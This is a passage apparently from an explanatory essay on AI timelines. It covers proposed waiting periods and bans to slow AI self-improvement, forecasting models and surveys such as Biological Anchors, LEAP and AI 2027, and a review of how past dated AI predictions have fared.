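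If runaway AI improvement stopped early, AI systems might need a new way of making chips to get much better. Ord estimates that developing one could take decades, though AI might shorten that. Companies a few months behind the leader might also reach the same limit before the leader could do much with its advantage. If the limit were far off, the leader could pull far ahead, and most of the remaining time to technological maturity would be spent on experiments and construction.

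### Deliberate speed limits

The interval also depends on whether people choose to lengthen it. Several proposals made in 2026 would slow the feedback loop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law on frontier AI and described steps Anthropic was already taking. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

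A compulsory wait sets a minimum generation time, which rules out a mathematical singularity. If each generation doubled the efficiency of software, a trillionfold gain would take 40 generations. The waiting alone would take about a year and a half at 14 days per generation, and almost ten years at 90 days.

But a waiting period limits the number of generations, and a company could respond by making each one a bigger improvement. If every generation were ten times as efficient as the last, 12 generations would be enough, and a 90-day wait for each would add only three years. Older models that had completed their waiting period could also keep doing research during each wait.

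A California bill would address part of this problem. The state's attorney general backed it as a way to slow AI down, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill combines a waiting period with a cap on the share of a company's computing power that can go to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents. Both rules would start in April 2027 and apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on such research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. A cap on the share lets research grow as fast as a company's total computing power, so it would slow a software explosion more than an industrial one.

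Two proposals in Congress go further. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence permanently. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Khanna's ban would delay the onset of superhuman AI. If Sanders's ban held everywhere, humanity would approach technological maturity at closer to the pace of human research.

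The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objects to slowing self-improvement at all and would rather open it up to everyone. In a June post that Willison (2026) quotes, Howard suggested that if companies really wanted to slow down, the one with the best model could stop using it for frontier research while letting everyone else use it. Howard argued that the frontier then couldn't advance, by definition, but a rival could use the best model to build a better one. The rule would still stop the leader from pulling further ahead, which a waiting period for everyone might not do.

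Binder doubts that any country could hold back an industrial explosion for long, because the profits would be enormous and some other country would go ahead. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output, which is a strong argument against relying on a permanent ban in one country. Competitors would give up much less by waiting a few months between generations, but the cost of waiting also rises as growth gets faster, so governments would find it easiest to agree on such a wait before the explosion began.

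## How forecasts of transformative AI use the idea

Governments that want to slow an intelligence explosion need to estimate when one might start. Most people who now try to date advanced AI avoid the word "singularity" and ignore Vinge's claim that no one can predict what happens after one, but they keep much of the idea. They choose a threshold, such as the first AI that could replace a company's researchers, and estimate when developers will cross it. They care about the date because they expect enormous consequences afterwards. Some also model a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that leads to the next threshold.

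Forecasters have also tried to quantify those consequences. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on shorter-range questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of mattering as much by 2040 as electricity did, a 24% chance of mattering as much as agriculture, and an 11% chance of mattering as much as the rise of humans. Vinge chose that last comparison in 1993, so the experts think a change on the scale he had in mind is possible but unlikely by 2040.

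The experts were also cautious about economic growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gave only a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050, even if AI advanced rapidly. That 10% rate is well below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, which is 30%.

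### What forecasters try to date

Forecasters define transformative AI by its effects on the world and AGI by what a system can do. Under LEAP's definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as employing a person.

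People who worry about the feedback loop are more interested in when AI will take over AI research. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, defines its milestones by what an AI company would choose. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI that a company would rather rely on alone for its research than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. People could still be useful at that point. The group's next milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually everything. Superintelligence would come later still, because it has to be far better than those experts.

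A forecast date also depends on whether the forecaster means the first working system, its widespread use or its effects on society. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, give the example of a researcher and an economist who could both be right, although the researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and the economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045.

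Small changes in a question's wording can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047 and, according to the journal version, a 10% chance of this by 2027. But they gave even odds of every occupation being fully automatable only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart.

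The date for occupations may be later than the date for tasks because people imagine different things when they read "occupation" and "task". This is more likely than the explanation Sarma and colleagues suggest, that full automation is harder because companies must also put the machines to use. The question asked whether occupations would be automatable, which depends only on what machines could do. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for tasks moved 13 years closer and the date for occupations moved 48 years closer.

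Survey forecasts also depend on the analysts' methods. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. For example, if someone gives a 10% chance within ten years, 20% within twenty and 35% within fifty, the year when their forecast reaches 50% depends on the curve the analyst chooses.

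### Computing power as a clock

The most influential model of the early 2020s, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors, forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating the computation needed to train it. Cotra built the model in 2020 for Open Philanthropy and based her estimates on comparisons with living things. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹. She weighted these and several estimates in between, then projected when cheaper chips, better software and bigger budgets would make each affordable. The median date was about 2050.

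Unlike Kurzweil, Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a mind as well as to run one, but her highest training estimate is 10¹⁷ times her lowest. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth a year, going from her lowest estimate to her highest would take 24 years. Her median forecast therefore depends heavily on how much weight she gives each biological comparison.

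In Cotra's 2020 model, chips and software improve at rates she set in advance, so there is no feedback loop. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because useful AI might attract more money and help with research well before the threshold. She accounted for this feedback by judgement rather than with an equation. Sarma and colleagues cite a later analysis that applied newer data to models of this kind and arrived at a date of about 2030.

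In Davidson's 2023 model, AI gradually takes over research tasks, and each gain speeds up the next. The model calculates how long AI takes to go from helping slightly with research to fully replacing human researchers. Under a wide range of assumptions, this might happen within a few years. But Sarma and colleagues add that the result depends mostly on how fast the modeller thinks automation will proceed.

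### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys rely on people's judgement instead of a model. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found that the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. They defined this as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much less demanding standard than outperforming everyone at every task. Their respondents expected superintelligence to follow within thirty years, which would be very slow for an intelligence explosion.

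LEAP's latest dates come from a survey in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

These dates make AGI look closer than the experts think it is, because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, its overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. That puts the experts' overall median in the late 2050s.

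Users of the forecasting website Metaculus give much earlier dates. Their median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues point out that a platform needs a question that somebody can eventually settle, so it uses a narrower test, which AI could pass before it meets most definitions of AGI.

These medians don't show whether the respondents had a feedback loop in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that addressed feedback more directly. Forecasters estimated the probability that AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would triple the pace. The median was 20% for specialists in AI forecasting and 8% for superforecasters. Even if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters put the probability of such a speedup at 18%.

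### *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The group estimated how long each stage of progress would take at the pace of human research, then divided that time by the speed-up it expected from AI at that stage. If the work between two milestones would take people ten years, it would take two years with AI that makes research five times as fast, and less than five months with AI that makes it 25 times as fast. These speed-ups allow the scenario to go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Its later dates depend heavily on speed-ups that nobody could measure in advance.

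In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to lengthen this period further, not counting any help from AI.

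The group's later AI Futures Model calculates the loop's speed-up instead of assuming it, but the result depends on uncertain estimates of how much AI helps. The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would reach the first milestone, an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

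In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up human engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. After three doublings, the gain is 4, and engineers work five times as fast.

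### Forecasts that moved closer in 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change partly to METR's time horizons, which had been growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also reduced the length of the tasks an automated coder would need to complete at an 80% success rate from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that reduction would bring the date forward by about six months even if AI progressed no faster.

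In May, Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. His main reason was that AI had become good at most of the engineering that AI research requires. He called this a reluctant view, because he wasn't sure society was ready.

The largest change came in November, after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of so large a speedup by November had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model. They calculated that the speedup put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although other measures had been running behind it.

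The forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They also compared several ways of estimating when the superhuman researcher will arrive.

| Method | Estimated date | Does further automation speed up progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 | No |
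| Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 | No |
| Extending staff's reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 | No |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Yes |

The last method treats the current speed-up as an input rather than an output. It gives the earliest date, partly because of the loop and partly because its simulations start with AI that has better judgement. Most of the other methods still give 2027. The forecast for this milestone therefore depends more on how fast AI is already improving than on further acceleration. Further acceleration would matter more for what comes afterwards.

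The new forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate. A result that was very unlikely under a model could mean that the model was wrong, but it is also a reason to check the result. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not be surprised if the new pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, there was little reason to change the forecast.

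LEAP's experts expect AGI more than twenty years later than the AI Futures Project expects its milestones, mainly because the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve. Definitions can't explain the gap, because AI that beats the best experts at virtually everything would meet LEAP's standard of ability, and the AI Futures Project thinks this could happen before 2028. LEAP also requires the AI to be affordable, on sale and recognised by most of the panel, and its members answered months before METR's report, but these differences would normally account for only a few years of the gap.

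### Planning without an agreed date

Sarma and colleagues review these forecasts without choosing between them. They treat the loop as one of the main questions on which forecasters disagree, rather than as an input or output of a forecast. They recommend that governments treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as military planners do with wars that may never happen, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their plans.

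For example, they would reconsider the assumptions behind later dates if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks, or had substantially automated more than half of AI research. The closest published figure is Anthropic's own estimate of 26% for August, though it covers only one company.

The review is a small example of the automation it discusses, since language models wrote most of its text. People directed the work, checked the facts and corrected citations that the models had made up. The review still defines "high-level machine intelligence" inconsistently, in one place as outperforming people at every task and in another as carrying out most professions as well as a typical person.

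### How the dated forecasts have done

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, collects many of the best-known failed predictions. It is a biased sample because it excludes predictions that came true. The table combines some of its entries with forecasts by Vinge, von Foerster and Kurzweil, and with several recent ones.

| Forecaster and year | Prediction | Status in December 2026 |
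|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion by 1968 | Missed: Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Von Foerster's team, 1960 | World population will become infinite in November 2026, give or take five and a half years | Date passed: population is just over 8 billion and growth is slowing |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | There will probably be an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Missed |
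| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any human work by 1985 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | A machine will have an average person's general intelligence by 1978 | Missed |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Computers will have humanlike abilities by about 2010 | Missed |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | AI will reach human level by 2029, and the singularity will come in 2045 | Both open |
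| Elon Musk, 2024 | AGI will arrive by 2025 | Missed: he moved the date to 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Even odds that AI will solve a famous open mathematical problem by about 2054 | Happened in September 2026, about 28 years early |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2027 | Open |
| Jack Clark, 2026 | At least a 60% chance that AI can build its successor without people by the end of 2028 | Open |

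Minsky later said the magazine that printed his prediction had misquoted him. Good said only that his machine was more likely than not to be built, so its failure to appear doesn't show that his probability was unreasonable.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a larger sample in 2012, including 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Sarma and colleagues call this tendency "moving horizon" bias, though they note that the data are limited. LEAP's median of 2050, which is 24 years away, fits this pattern, but the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 does not.

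Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. In 2016, AI Impacts reported that this result came from Armstrong and Sotala misreading their own spreadsheet, and the two agreed. AI Impacts also compared groups of predictors and found that people working on AGI gave considerably earlier dates than other AI researchers. AGI researchers might know more about the subject, but people who think AGI is close are also more likely to work on it.

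Recent short-range forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In LEAP's spring survey, experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a figure of just over three hours.

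Todd and most other forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but they were right that it would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### What so few events can show

A prediction that AGI will arrive by a certain year can be proved wrong once that year ends, but nobody can show that a prediction was too late until AGI exists. Until then, the only predicted arrival dates that can be proved wrong are those that were too early. Someone who predicted in 1965 that AGI would arrive in 2100 may turn out to be much further off than Simon was, but wouldn't yet appear on a list of failed predictions. A long list of failures therefore shows that many early forecasters were too confident, but not that AGI is still far away.

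The number of failures is also less informative than it looks, because the forecasts were not independent. If six forecasters independently gave dates that were each equally likely to be too early or too late, the chance that all six would be too early is only 1 in 64. But the forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s knew one another and had the same hopes for the same methods, so their failed predictions were closer to one mistake than to several. Likewise, dozens of forecasts about recent benchmarks were too slow for the same reason, that AI was improving faster than expected.

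Predicting benchmark progress accurately does not show who is right about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted the year's progress about equally well. Someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what AGI requires can expect rapid progress on them and still think AGI is decades away.

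Forecasts of earlier milestones will provide better evidence, because there are more of them and they can be checked sooner. The AI Futures Project's prediction of a superhuman AI researcher could be proved wrong within 13 months, while LEAP's median date for AGI is decades away. But the prediction is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing down, and Anthropic has already delayed training its next model. If 2027 ends without such an AI, forecasters may still disagree about whether the prediction was wrong or deliberate delays postponed the milestone.
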